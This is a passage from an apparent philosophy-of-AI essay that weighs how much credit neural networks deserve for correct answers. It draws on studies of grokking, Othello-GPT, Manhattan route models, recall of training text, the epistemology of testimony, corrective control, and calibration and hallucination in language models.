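They also tracked how the method developed by removing the five frequencies from the output at each stage of training and measuring how much the error on the training pairs rose. For the first 1,400 passes or so, the network memorised answers and made no use of the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them raised the error more and more, because the network was moving from memory to the rule, although the ordinary training and test errors stayed flat. The test error dropped suddenly only after the memorised answers faded over the next few thousand passes. The likely cause is weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights,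 because the rule needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do.

If 100 and 50 are one of the training pairs, the network answers 37 at pass 1,400 and again at pass 14,000. The first answer is creditable to its memory and the second to its ability to add. In between, both contribute, and this is the kind of case where Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio doubt that credit can be divided. The team's measurements help somewhat, since they show how much worse the network does without the rule. But if either memory or the rule would have been enough by itself, removing just one makes no difference, so measurements of this kind can't be used to assign them definite shares.

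### The board inside Othello-GPT

The board game Othello is harder to master from examples than addition. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may have changed many times.

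Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. In new games, the network's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the team trained another copy on data that left out all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

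The team then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate classifier trained to infer some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These probes had to infer whether each square was empty, black or white, and the best were wrong about only 1.7% of squares. But a probe is trained on the right answers, so it might learn to reconstruct the board from traces of the moves. Probes of the same kind on an untrained copy of the network were wrong about 26% of squares, so training had given Othello-GPT something that the probes couldn't easily compute on their own.

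Those probes could combine activations in complicated ways. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong more than 20% of the time. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well when they label discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. A probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, even when the network contains the information.

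Li and colleagues then edited the network's internal board. They chose a square in a game in progress, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, say from white to black, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses this board, it should predict moves that are legal in the altered position. They tested 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game and 1,000 that couldn't. Counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position in the first group and 0.06 in the second. Judged against the altered positions, its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. The impossible positions are the more impressive test because no training game could have contained them.

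### Why decoding information does not show that a model uses it

The editing experiment was necessary because a network can carry information that has no effect on its answers. The daylight model at the water plant receives the whole picture, including the handle, so a probe on its first layer could probably recover the handle's angle. But the model's reports depend only on the sky, so a successful probe would be no reason to credit the model with reading valves. The same caution applies to probes for truth in language models.

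Editing a network's activations gives stronger evidence because researchers can change one thing and measure what follows. But a large enough change can disrupt almost any network, so they need to show that the output changes in the particular way expected from the edit, and that other edits of similar size don't have the same effect. The Othello-GPT edits met the first requirement, because the network's new predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board.

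### Directions through Manhattan

Some later studies found networks that performed well with much less orderly methods. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins by warning that a high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a model tracks the board. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

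Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on routes, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and another from random walks. The shortest-route model gave the true shortest route on 97% of new trips.

To test for a coherent map, the researchers chose two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still to reach. A model with an accurate map should allow the same continuations after both. On this measure, called sequence compression, the true map scores 1, while the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The drawing needed flyovers across other streets, and some roads labelled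 north-west ran east.

When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10% of its turns, the share fell to 6%. The random-walk model still gave valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

These results show that something is wrong, but they don't identify the cause. A driver with a perfect map would also try to turn into streets that don't exist if he lost track of where he was. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk model and found that its problem was largely that it lost track of the taxi's position. For 99.6% of intersections, they could recover the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They could also recover most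 of the streets. They then replaced the signal for the taxi's actual intersection with the signal for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It did so in 8% of trials when they used signals for random intersections, and never without the edit.

The model makes mistakes because the signals for thousands of intersections overlap. Training includes few long journeys that are still far from their destination, and on these the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Confusing two intersections often still leads to a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar signals. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of test rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In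 Sosa's terms, much of the model's seat was sound but the situation was unfavourable.

This defence doesn't cover the shortest-route model, which finds the routes most passengers want. Beckmann and colleagues could recover only 12.7% of its intersections to the same standard, and their probes found the right next intersection for 23.5% of moves, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk model. In the 2024 experiment, a probe had recovered the shortest-route model's current intersection in 91% of cases, but that figure is an average over points on typical routes, not a count of intersections. The model's map is therefore poor, though it does have a working "compass", a signal for the direction of the destination that affects which way it turns.

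### Planets without Newton's law

The same question arises in physics, where people have predicted the motions of the planets with very different theories. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses that weakens with the square of the distance between them, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*².

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. To test whether it had found Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further on different tasks and examined how it generalised. They reasoned that someone who understands a law can apply it to a new problem after a few examples.

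In one test, the researchers gave the model some of the true forces on the planets and had it predict the rest. They then used a formula-search program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on one of the masses, through the cosine of a cosine. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities.

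The researchers returned to Othello and trained models to output the whole board. Even when a model got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the true one. The researchers suggest that such models recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves. But the models' earlier training had taught them something more general. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves correctly identified the player with more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

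Both experiments measure what a model learns next, which is only indirect evidence of how it did the original task. Kepler had no law of gravity and would have failed the test on forces, but he could predict orbits. The 2025 results are therefore evidence against crediting the transformer with Newton's law, but not against crediting it with its predictions of planets' positions.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a follow-up by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), suggests that Kepler is a useful comparison. They found a fault in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the model an arbitrary symbol for each. The model had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly. They trained new models on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to make the models robust. In a model that could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions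 of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In a model that could use only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first model fits ellipses and the second computes forces, but their evidence for this difference comes only from probes. Any model that predicts the next position well has much of the information about the force, because acceleration is roughly (*r*ₙ₊₁ − 2*r*ₙ + *r*ₙ₋₁)/Δ*t*², where the *r*s are three successive positions and Δ*t* is the time between them. The force was also fairly easy to recover from the model that supposedly doesn't use it. A better test would be to edit the force inside each model and check whether the planet's predicted position changes accordingly.

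### Tacit knowledge as a causal structure

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to describe what researchers look for in these experiments. Davies places tacit knowledge between merely conforming to a rule and knowing it explicitly. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match it, as the daylight model's did for a month. It has explicit knowledge if the rule is written down inside it and the system consults it, as in older AI programs. It has tacit knowledge if nothing inside it states the rule, but a structure there corresponds to the rule and explains what the system does.

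Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism is responsible for all of them.
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs with the same meaning share some internal property that engages this mechanism.

The second condition separates the lookup table from the adding network. Deleting one entry from the table affects one sum, while removing one frequency from the network affects its sums in general. Budding's main example is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed a language model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then answered other questions consistently with the new location, and described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. If it had memorised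 each question separately, the edit would have changed only one answer.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition, because a word such as "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in each context. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough, and that language models represent similar meanings by similar patterns. This is plausible, but patterns can be similar for other reasons. In the taxi model, intersections with similar patterns tended to have the same legal moves, though they might be miles apart. The case therefore depends mostly on experiments like the one with the Eiffel Tower, and Budding calls the evidence so far preliminary.

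It is also doubtful whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. Someone can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it, and can use the rule only for language, whereas beliefs can usually be used for many purposes. Budding sets this dispute aside, and we can too, because a model can get credit for an answer whether or not it has knowledge.

However, a systematic structure can still be the wrong one. A single mechanism explains the overlap run's answers to thousands of sentence pairs, and that mechanism could count as tacit knowledge of the false rule that a sentence entails any rearrangement of its words. Causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern, so anyone who attributes tacit knowledge has to say which pattern matters for the task, just as a reliabilist has to say which type of process to judge.

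### Whether a patchwork of rules is a competence

Many networks probably have a collection of rules of thumb that each work in some cases, rather than a single law or a table of answers. Vafa and colleagues cite separate studies that found such "bags of heuristics" in models trained on Othello and on arithmetic. Some philosophers hold that an inner structure represents something in the world only if it shares that thing's structure and the system uses the match. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk taxi model meets both conditions. A collection of heuristics may match the world's structure only in fragments, which raises the question of whether it can be a competence at all.

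Sosa's definition of competence doesn't require any particular match. Suppose the lookup table for clock addition is given one rule, that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. If the training pairs are a random 30% of all pairs, the table now has the answer to about 30% of the unseen pairs, up from 0.9%. It still can't add, but it is no longer just a record of its training pairs. With enough further rules it would cover every pair, and it would then be hard to deny that it could add. The column method that children learn also combines memorised single-digit sums with a rule for carrying.

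One could object that a patchwork succeeds without understanding. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that a model of the world must capture the simple laws behind the data as well as predict accurately. They speculate that only a model with those laws could cope with situations very unlike its training. That may be right, and it is a good reason to want such a model for scientific discovery. But a closer match to the underlying law didn't make their own models more accurate. The model limited to two positions, which seemed closer to Newton's law, made larger errors over long stretches than the one that seemed to fit ellipses, because it was more sensitive to noise. If credit for predicting orbits required Newton's law, the better predictor would get less credit.

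The match with the world matters less directly, by affecting how widely an ability applies. The adding network's rule works for every pair of numbers for the same reason it works for any one pair. When a network has learned a patchwork instead, success in one case is weaker evidence of success in the next, and the network can fail in places nobody would expect from its overall score. The shortest-route model, for example, can fail after a single wrong turn, which a passenger who had seen it plan a hundred perfect trips would not expect.

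How much credit that model deserves depends on which conditions are normal for giving directions. If a taxi always follows the suggested route, the model's sense of direction and local rules explain why it nearly always succeeds, and it deserves credit for those successes. But drivers miss turns and streets close for repairs, and people who can find their way around Manhattan can usually recover. By that standard the model is less competent than its 97% record suggests, because although it can plan a route, it can't reliably find the way again once the taxi has left that route.

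## A language model answering from its training text

Unlike the clock-addition network's sums, the date of a bridge collapse can't be computed. A language model with no access to search will probably still answer correctly that Scotland's Tay Bridge collapsed in December 1879. It has the date because people saw the wreckage, held an inquiry, wrote histories and corrected each other's mistakes, and some of their writing ended up in its training text. The answer is a success, but it isn't obvious who should get the credit for it.

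Nozick's conditions don't help much in deciding whether the model deserves credit for its answer. If the bridge had fallen a year later, the newspapers would have reported the later date, and the model would have learned 1880 instead. The answer therefore tracks the truth, but mostly because Victorian reporters and officials recorded the date correctly.

### Directions to the Sears Tower

People are often in a similar position. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, describes Morris, who has just arrived at Chicago's railway station and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, a lifelong resident, tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her straight away. Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is. But he is right because the passer-by is familiar with Chicago, so he deserves little credit for it. If so, knowledge can't be success for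 which the knower deserves credit.

Lackey assumes that Morris would not have believed someone who was obviously drunk, or who told him the tower was in France. She would deny that he knew anything if he accepted whatever he heard, "much like a robot would". But these precautions don't explain why he is right about the exact location, because a sober liar or a resident with a poor sense of direction might have looked just as trustworthy. A credit theorist could require Morris to be able to tell such people from reliable informants. Lackey replies that hardly anyone could meet this requirement. An airline passenger can't tell whether the woman in the next seat is really a nurse called Amanda, and a student new to physics can't assess the teacher.

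Credit theorists also want to deny credit in Gettier cases, and this leads to Lackey's dilemma:

- If the standard for credit is strict enough to exclude people in Gettier cases, it also excludes Morris, who has knowledge.
- If the standard is lenient enough to include Morris, it also includes people in Gettier cases, who don't have knowledge.

Lackey's first example is a woman who, like Henry, happens to look at the only real barn in the area. Her eyesight explains her true belief far more than Morris's choice of passer-by explains his. Many people think Henry knows, so this example isn't decisive, and Sosa accepts that people like Henry have animal knowledge. Lackey's other examples involve intervening luck and are harder to dismiss.

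The dilemma is a problem for anyone who defines knowledge as creditable success, but we can still ask how much credit a model deserves. Lackey's description of Morris suggests that it deserves little. Morris at least chose someone to ask and could have refused to believe her. A language model in training gets whatever text its makers supply, and each passage adjusts its weights. The makers often filter the text first, but then they are choosing the sources, not the model.

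### Sosa's quarterback

Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the comparison with American football, where a quarterback's pass comes from his own competence, but a touchdown pass shows the competence of the whole team. Similarly, Morris's true belief shows the competence of a group of people, and he contributes a small part of it by taking in what he hears.

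Lackey doubts that Morris contributes even that much. She compares him to a quarterback who knows not to throw to the other team or into the crowd, but doesn't know whether the player who catches the ball is well placed. She also doubts that the group deserves the rest of the credit. If Morris had asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, the group's competence would have been the same, but his belief would have been false.

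She also argues that if knowledge requires only partial credit, Gettier cases will count as knowledge again. In her example, Isabella spends three days on a long proof. One night her roommate removes a negation sign, and the next night she adds one somewhere else. The changes happen to cancel out, so Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Isabella did most of the work and surely deserves partial credit, but she doesn't know that the conclusion is true.

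Sosa's later definition of knowledge suggests an answer. It requires that the correctness of a belief show some competence of the believer's, and that it also fully show a competence seated at least partly in the believer. This second competence may include other people's contributions. The passer-by's knowledge of Chicago is part of such a wider competence, but the roommate's jokes aren't, because they cancelled out only by chance, and so Isabella's skill and the jokes together don't make up an ability to reach true conclusions. This seems right about both cases, but Sosa still has to say which combinations of people have a competence, which is the generality problem again.

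The same reasoning applies to the model. Suppose a surveyor records the wrong length for a bridge, and a printer's error happens to restore the true figure. A model that learned the length from the printed book would answer correctly, and it could use the same kind of process that produces "1879", but its answer would be right by luck. Examining the weights would not reveal the difference, because the printer's error happened before training.

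Unlike in the grammar run, credit for a recalled fact depends on a suitable history as well as on the weights. A file of random numbers that happened to match the grammar run's weights would have the same competence, since its rule gives correct answers about sentences from anywhere. Sosa distinguishes between explaining why someone has a belief and explaining why the belief is correct. If a random file happened to store "1879", its weights would explain why the model outputs 1879, but nothing would explain why 1879 is the right year.

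We can still credit the model with recalling the date of the collapse, though not with discovering it. The model retains the date through billions of other adjustments to its weights and gives it in answer to questions worded in many ways. When researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower, its answers to several related questions changed too, so a stored fact can be more than a memorised sentence.

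### Cooperation and careful listening

In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, Greco has come to distinguish between generating knowledge, as when someone sees a thing or reasons it out, and transmitting it from one person to another. In transmission, the success belongs to the speaker and hearer acting together, as when two players complete a pass, and neither has to deserve most of the credit. According to Greco, this also explains why people can easily pass on knowledge between friends but can't do so where suspicion has replaced trust.

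The reporters of 1879 were writing for newspaper readers, not cooperating with a language model, and the engineers who collected the text well over a century later couldn't ask them to take part in anything. A historian who reads an old newspaper isn't in contact with its reporter either, so one could stretch joint agency to cover the model, but the historian at least knows she is relying on someone. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that language models can't recognise their dependence on others and so can't belong to a group that understands something together. That argument is about understanding, but if it is right, it also counts against treating the model as a partner in Greco's sense.

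In *Two problems of easy credit*, Riggs instead doubts that Morris knows where the tower is. Believing a random stranger unquestioningly is poor practice, and Morris doesn't need to do it. He can walk east assuming that the tower is probably there. If another visitor asked him the way a minute later, he ought to say that someone had just told him it was two blocks east.

Riggs thinks people who do gain knowledge from others are more careful. They check what they hear against what they already believe, and they would notice if the speaker hesitated or seemed to be lying. He compares this to choosing a melon by its appearance. If the shopper's reasons are good, they help explain why the melon turns out to be delicious, not just why she bought it. In the same way, a careful listener's abilities help explain why her belief is true.

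This sort of care is hard to find in ordinary training. Suppose one document gives 1897 as the year the Tay Bridge fell and thousands give 1879. The model will probably learn 1879, but this may be because the majority outweighed the exception, not because the model compared the claim with background beliefs. In that case, it would have learned 1897 if thousands of documents had made the same mistake. To show that a model has an ability like the careful listener's, researchers would have to show that a claim from an unreliable source changes the model less than the same claim from a reliable one, with the number of copies held equal.

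### Counting and tracing the documents

Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much a model's answers depend on repetition in its training text. For questions from trivia tests, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

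Questions about obscure subjects might just be harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to certain questions. Removing the documents lowered its accuracy on questions that many documents had covered, which supports a causal link between the text and the answers. The BLOOM figures are old, and newer models recall far more, but the experiment shows why a model's success with famous events is weak evidence that it will succeed with obscure ones.

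How often people make a claim is also an imperfect guide to its truth, since people repeat each other's mistakes. If a thousand people had all heard the location of the Sears Tower from one confused resident, asking all of them would be no better than asking him. A model that learns whatever people write most often will be right only on subjects where most of what they write is right.

Counting documents doesn't show which ones affected a particular answer. Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated this with influence functions. The method approximates how an answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight:

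influence of *d* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*d*)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer, *L*(*d*) is the model's error on document *d*, and *H* describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. A positive value means the document made the answer more likely.

The team applied this to two models and five million of their training documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents mostly differed from question to question. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many problems of one type. These documents often showed a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line, but usually didn't contain the answers. Five million documents are a small part of the training text, so an answer could have appeared elsewhere. But the shared influence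 is what we would expect if the models had learned a method.

Even when a model answers a factual question, the training documents that most affect its answer may not be the ones that state the fact. Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that ordinary text search was better than their influence method at finding documents that stated a fact, but the influence method was better at finding documents that affected the model's answer. A model might, for example, guess a footballer's birthplace from his name. If the guess is right, it resembles Lottie's true belief about her lottery ticket, because it is based on the odds and not on information about this player. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, finds passages in a model's training text that match its output word for word. A match shows where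 the words could have come from, but not that the model would have answered differently without that passage.

### Inherited corrections and live ones

These studies show that text affects answers. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks when that influence helps to make them true. He calls an output answerable to its subject when a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. He distinguishes three relations between a model and the world:

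- Causal ancestry means only that the training material shaped the output.
- Derivative answerability means that the training material had already been through corrections aimed at the facts, and that the effects of those corrections survived training.
- Live answerability means that a new mismatch can still reach the system and change its output.

Propaganda shows why ancestry in the training text isn't enough for derivative answerability. A large body of propaganda can shape a model as strongly as scientific measurements can, but its writers revised it to persuade people or to follow a party line, so the model inherits corrections towards those aims rather than towards the truth. A model's answer about the date of the Tay Bridge collapse has derivative answerability because historians and officials corrected their accounts against records of the event.

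The distinction applies even to identical sentences. In Reynolds's example, a laboratory uses a calibrated instrument to report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, and later checks could expose the instrument's errors. A model working only from text could produce the same sentence because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. Both sentences may be true, but only the laboratory's depends on what is in the sample. Reynolds calls this kind of patterned support "truth-tracking", a looser use of the term than Nozick's that doesn't require his two conditions.

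A model's derivative answerability ends when its training ends. Suppose an archivist discovers next week that the accepted number of deaths on the Tay Bridge is wrong. A model with frozen weights and no access to new text will keep giving the old number. If a user pastes the archivist's article into the conversation, the model may correct itself, but it will return to the old number in the next conversation unless the correction is saved.

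### What can correct an answer

Reynolds therefore assigns the ability to correct errors to the arrangement, meaning the model together with whatever prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers and reviewers can affect the output at the time. He calls this ability corrective control, and it has five features:

- **Target access:** changes in the relevant facts can reach the arrangement.
- **Detectability:** the arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard.
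- **Checking-route independence:** the check doesn't merely repeat the original error.
- **Attribution:** the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- **Effective uptake:** the arrangement can make a correction that improves the output in time.

An arrangement needs at least some of each feature, and the features must work together on the same error. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer's readings drift. If the staff ignore every warning, the arrangement has the first four features but lacks effective uptake. He doesn't combine the features into a score, because an arrangement can gain in one and lose in another.

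He also limits an arrangement to the people and records that can still affect the output or what happens to it. If an arrangement included everyone who had ever contributed to the training text, every model would have the corrective abilities of all of human science.

This boundary makes sense for correction, but it doesn't determine who deserves credit for a recalled fact. It excludes the reporters of 1879, although their work is a large part of why the answer is true. A retired engineer who no longer reads the news can still remember when the bridge fell, and his memory deserves credit even though no new discovery would reach him. A lack of corrective control limits the conditions in which an ability works. For a model without search, recall works only if the facts haven't changed since training.

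### Reynolds's proposed tests

Reynolds predicts that each addition to an arrangement will mainly help with tasks that need it. In one proposed experiment, a medical system would answer some questions answerable from clinical guidelines and others that depend on a new measurement of a patient. Access to documents should help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool with the measurement questions. It would count against his distinction if access to documents helped equally with both.

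Another proposal, concerning independence, is to compare two checkers that are equally accurate overall but differ in how often they repeat the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and each checker misjudges 100 of the 1,000. The first approves 80 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones, while the second approves 10 wrong answers and rejects 90 right ones. The second catches 70 more errors but also raises 70 more false alarms, so Reynolds wants to measure harmful interventions along with successful repairs.

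A further test would compare a frozen copy of a record with a live connection to it, both when the record changes and when it doesn't. Only the live connection should help after a change.

These experiments are proposals. Reynolds has used simulated data to check that his analysis can detect the effects he predicts, but he accepts that simulations can't show that real systems behave this way. He also concedes that a simpler theory could predict the result of the medical experiment, since guidelines and measurements are just different kinds of information. His account therefore has to predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than a theory that considers only what information was available. Until someone tests whether it does, the five features are best treated as a way of finding weaknesses in an arrangement, not as an established theory of its performance.

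### Answers that no document contains

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a society can rely on knowledge that most of its members couldn't justify for themselves, as long as people somewhere in the chain understand the reasons for it. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering, and engineers use equations that other people worked out. Hila grants that language models have something like animal knowledge and reliably transmit what people have already justified, but argues that they can't examine the reasons behind their information. On this view, if a model produces a new hypothesis, people have to validate and explain it before it counts as knowledge.

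This describes the Tay Bridge answer well. It also raises the question of whether an AI system can give people knowledge that it doesn't have itself, which Baggio examines in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*. On the question of credit, though, the harder cases for Hila are answers that nobody had justified in advance.

The clock-addition network is one such case, although it isn't a language model. Nobody gave it a method, and when it correctly adds a pair it wasn't trained on, it isn't passing on an answer from its training data. The mathematical problems that Ruis and colleagues studied are less clear-cut, because people had written down the procedures. The model may have got the method from that text, but it still had to apply it to new numbers.

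Hila could reply that such answers become knowledge only when a person checks them, which may be right about reflective knowledge. A later check gives people a reason to rely on the answer, but it can't explain why the answer was true. If a model adds two numbers correctly because it can add, the success is creditable to that ability before anyone looks at the result.

Many answers combine recall with something new. Suppose someone asks whether Albert Einstein had been born when the Tay Bridge fell, and no training document mentions the two together. The model can correctly answer that he had, since he was born in March 1879 and the bridge fell that December. One could test whether the model compares dates by giving it invented events with new dates and checking that its answers change as they should. If they do, the comparison is the model's own contribution, though the dates still depend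 on the people who recorded them.

In a similar example from Lackey, one person recognises a bird as a hawk and an expert tells her that it is a Harris's hawk. She deserves credit for recognising a hawk, and the expert for identifying the species. The division is almost as clear with the bridge and Einstein, but it is much less clear when a model draws on thousands of documents and nobody can tell which parts of its answer it inferred and which it took directly from them.

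## A language model judging whether it knows the answer

A language model that correctly dates the Tay Bridge collapse may just as fluently give a wrong date for the collapse of a village footbridge that hardly anyone has written about. Engineers call a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

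Few people know Kalai's birthday, so failing to recall it is a minor fault in a model. But the model also answered when it should have declined, which is a different fault. A model could be excellent at recalling facts and very bad at judging which facts it can recall. Sosa's theory treats recall and this judgment as separate competences, with the second operating on the first.

### Choosing when to shoot

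In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa describes a basketball player whose shooting gets less reliable as she moves away from the basket. Beyond some distance, she misses too often to count as competent. If she shoots from just inside that limit and scores through skill, the shot is apt. But if she doesn't know where her limit is, she would have shot just as readily from two steps further back, where scoring would have been mostly luck. A better player can also tell when she is within range, and shoots or passes accordingly.

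Sosa calls a performance fully apt when a competent assessment of the risk guides the performer to an apt attempt. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains that he had earlier defined reflective knowledge as an apt belief that one's first belief is apt, or animal knowledge that one has animal knowledge. Full aptness also requires the assessment to guide the performance. If a player correctly judges that she is in range but shoots only because time is running out, her judgement and shot are both apt, but the shot is not fully apt because the judgement did not guide it.

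For a language model, answering a question corresponds to taking a shot, and declining to answer corresponds to passing. Suppose two models have the same facts stored in their weights. The first answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. The second gives the same 60 right answers and declines the other 40. The second model deserves extra credit for answering only where it would be right. When both correctly answer "1879", however, it deserves no extra credit for the date, because the same ability to recall explains both successes.

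Sosa assesses forbearance on the same scale as attempts, so the 40 refusals can be creditable too, but only if they come from an ability to tell which questions the model knows the answer to. A model that declined all 100 questions would also make no errors, but it wouldn't need that ability.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be true. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUC measures discrimination, just as it measured how well the pneumonia networks ranked sick patients above healthy ones.

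Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 45 of the first 50 right and 15 of the other 50, but they state different levels of confidence:

| Model | Confidence on the first 50 | Confidence on the other 50 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 90% | 30% | 0.81 |
| Inflated | 99% | 80% | 0.81 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns 60% confidence to every answer and 60% of its answers are right. But this doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The inflated model is badly calibrated but ranks its answers as well as the sorted model does. Its makers could fix its calibration by replacing 99% with 90% and 80% with 30%. No such replacement would help the flat model, because it gives every answer the same number. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of a second-level competence.

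In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The larger models were fairly well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format, and their probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The team also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated on them.

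Later models could still be very overconfident. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 200 mathematical word problems and asked for its confidence in each answer. It was right 24% of the time, and its average confidence was 92%. When it was given a correct worked solution, it was right 97% of the time, but its confidence rose only to 99%.

### A signal for familiar names

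A model could state its confidence without any internal check on what it can recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a check inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

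They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activations into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. One feature responded almost only to known names and another almost only to unknown ones. The feature for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry Men". It also tended to be active for songs released after the model's training data ended.

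To test whether the model used these features, the team altered them. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

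Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had learned only to continue text. The same features controlled refusals in the version trained for conversation, so the later training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that led the model to decline to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The researchers suggested that some hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact requested.

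These experiments supply the guidance that Sosa's account requires, because the signal affects whether the model answers. But the signal may detect only that a name is familiar, which is different from having the answer. A model that answers whenever it recognises a name will do well on questions about what famous people are known for, but badly on questions about obscure details, such as who their dentists were.

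### Why training and grading reward guessing

In Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the argument about hallucination, the first cause is the task of predicting text. Any language model can double as a classifier that sorts statements into valid ones and errors, by checking whether the model gives a statement more than a certain probability. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, and test the classifier on an equal mix of the two. Then

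error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

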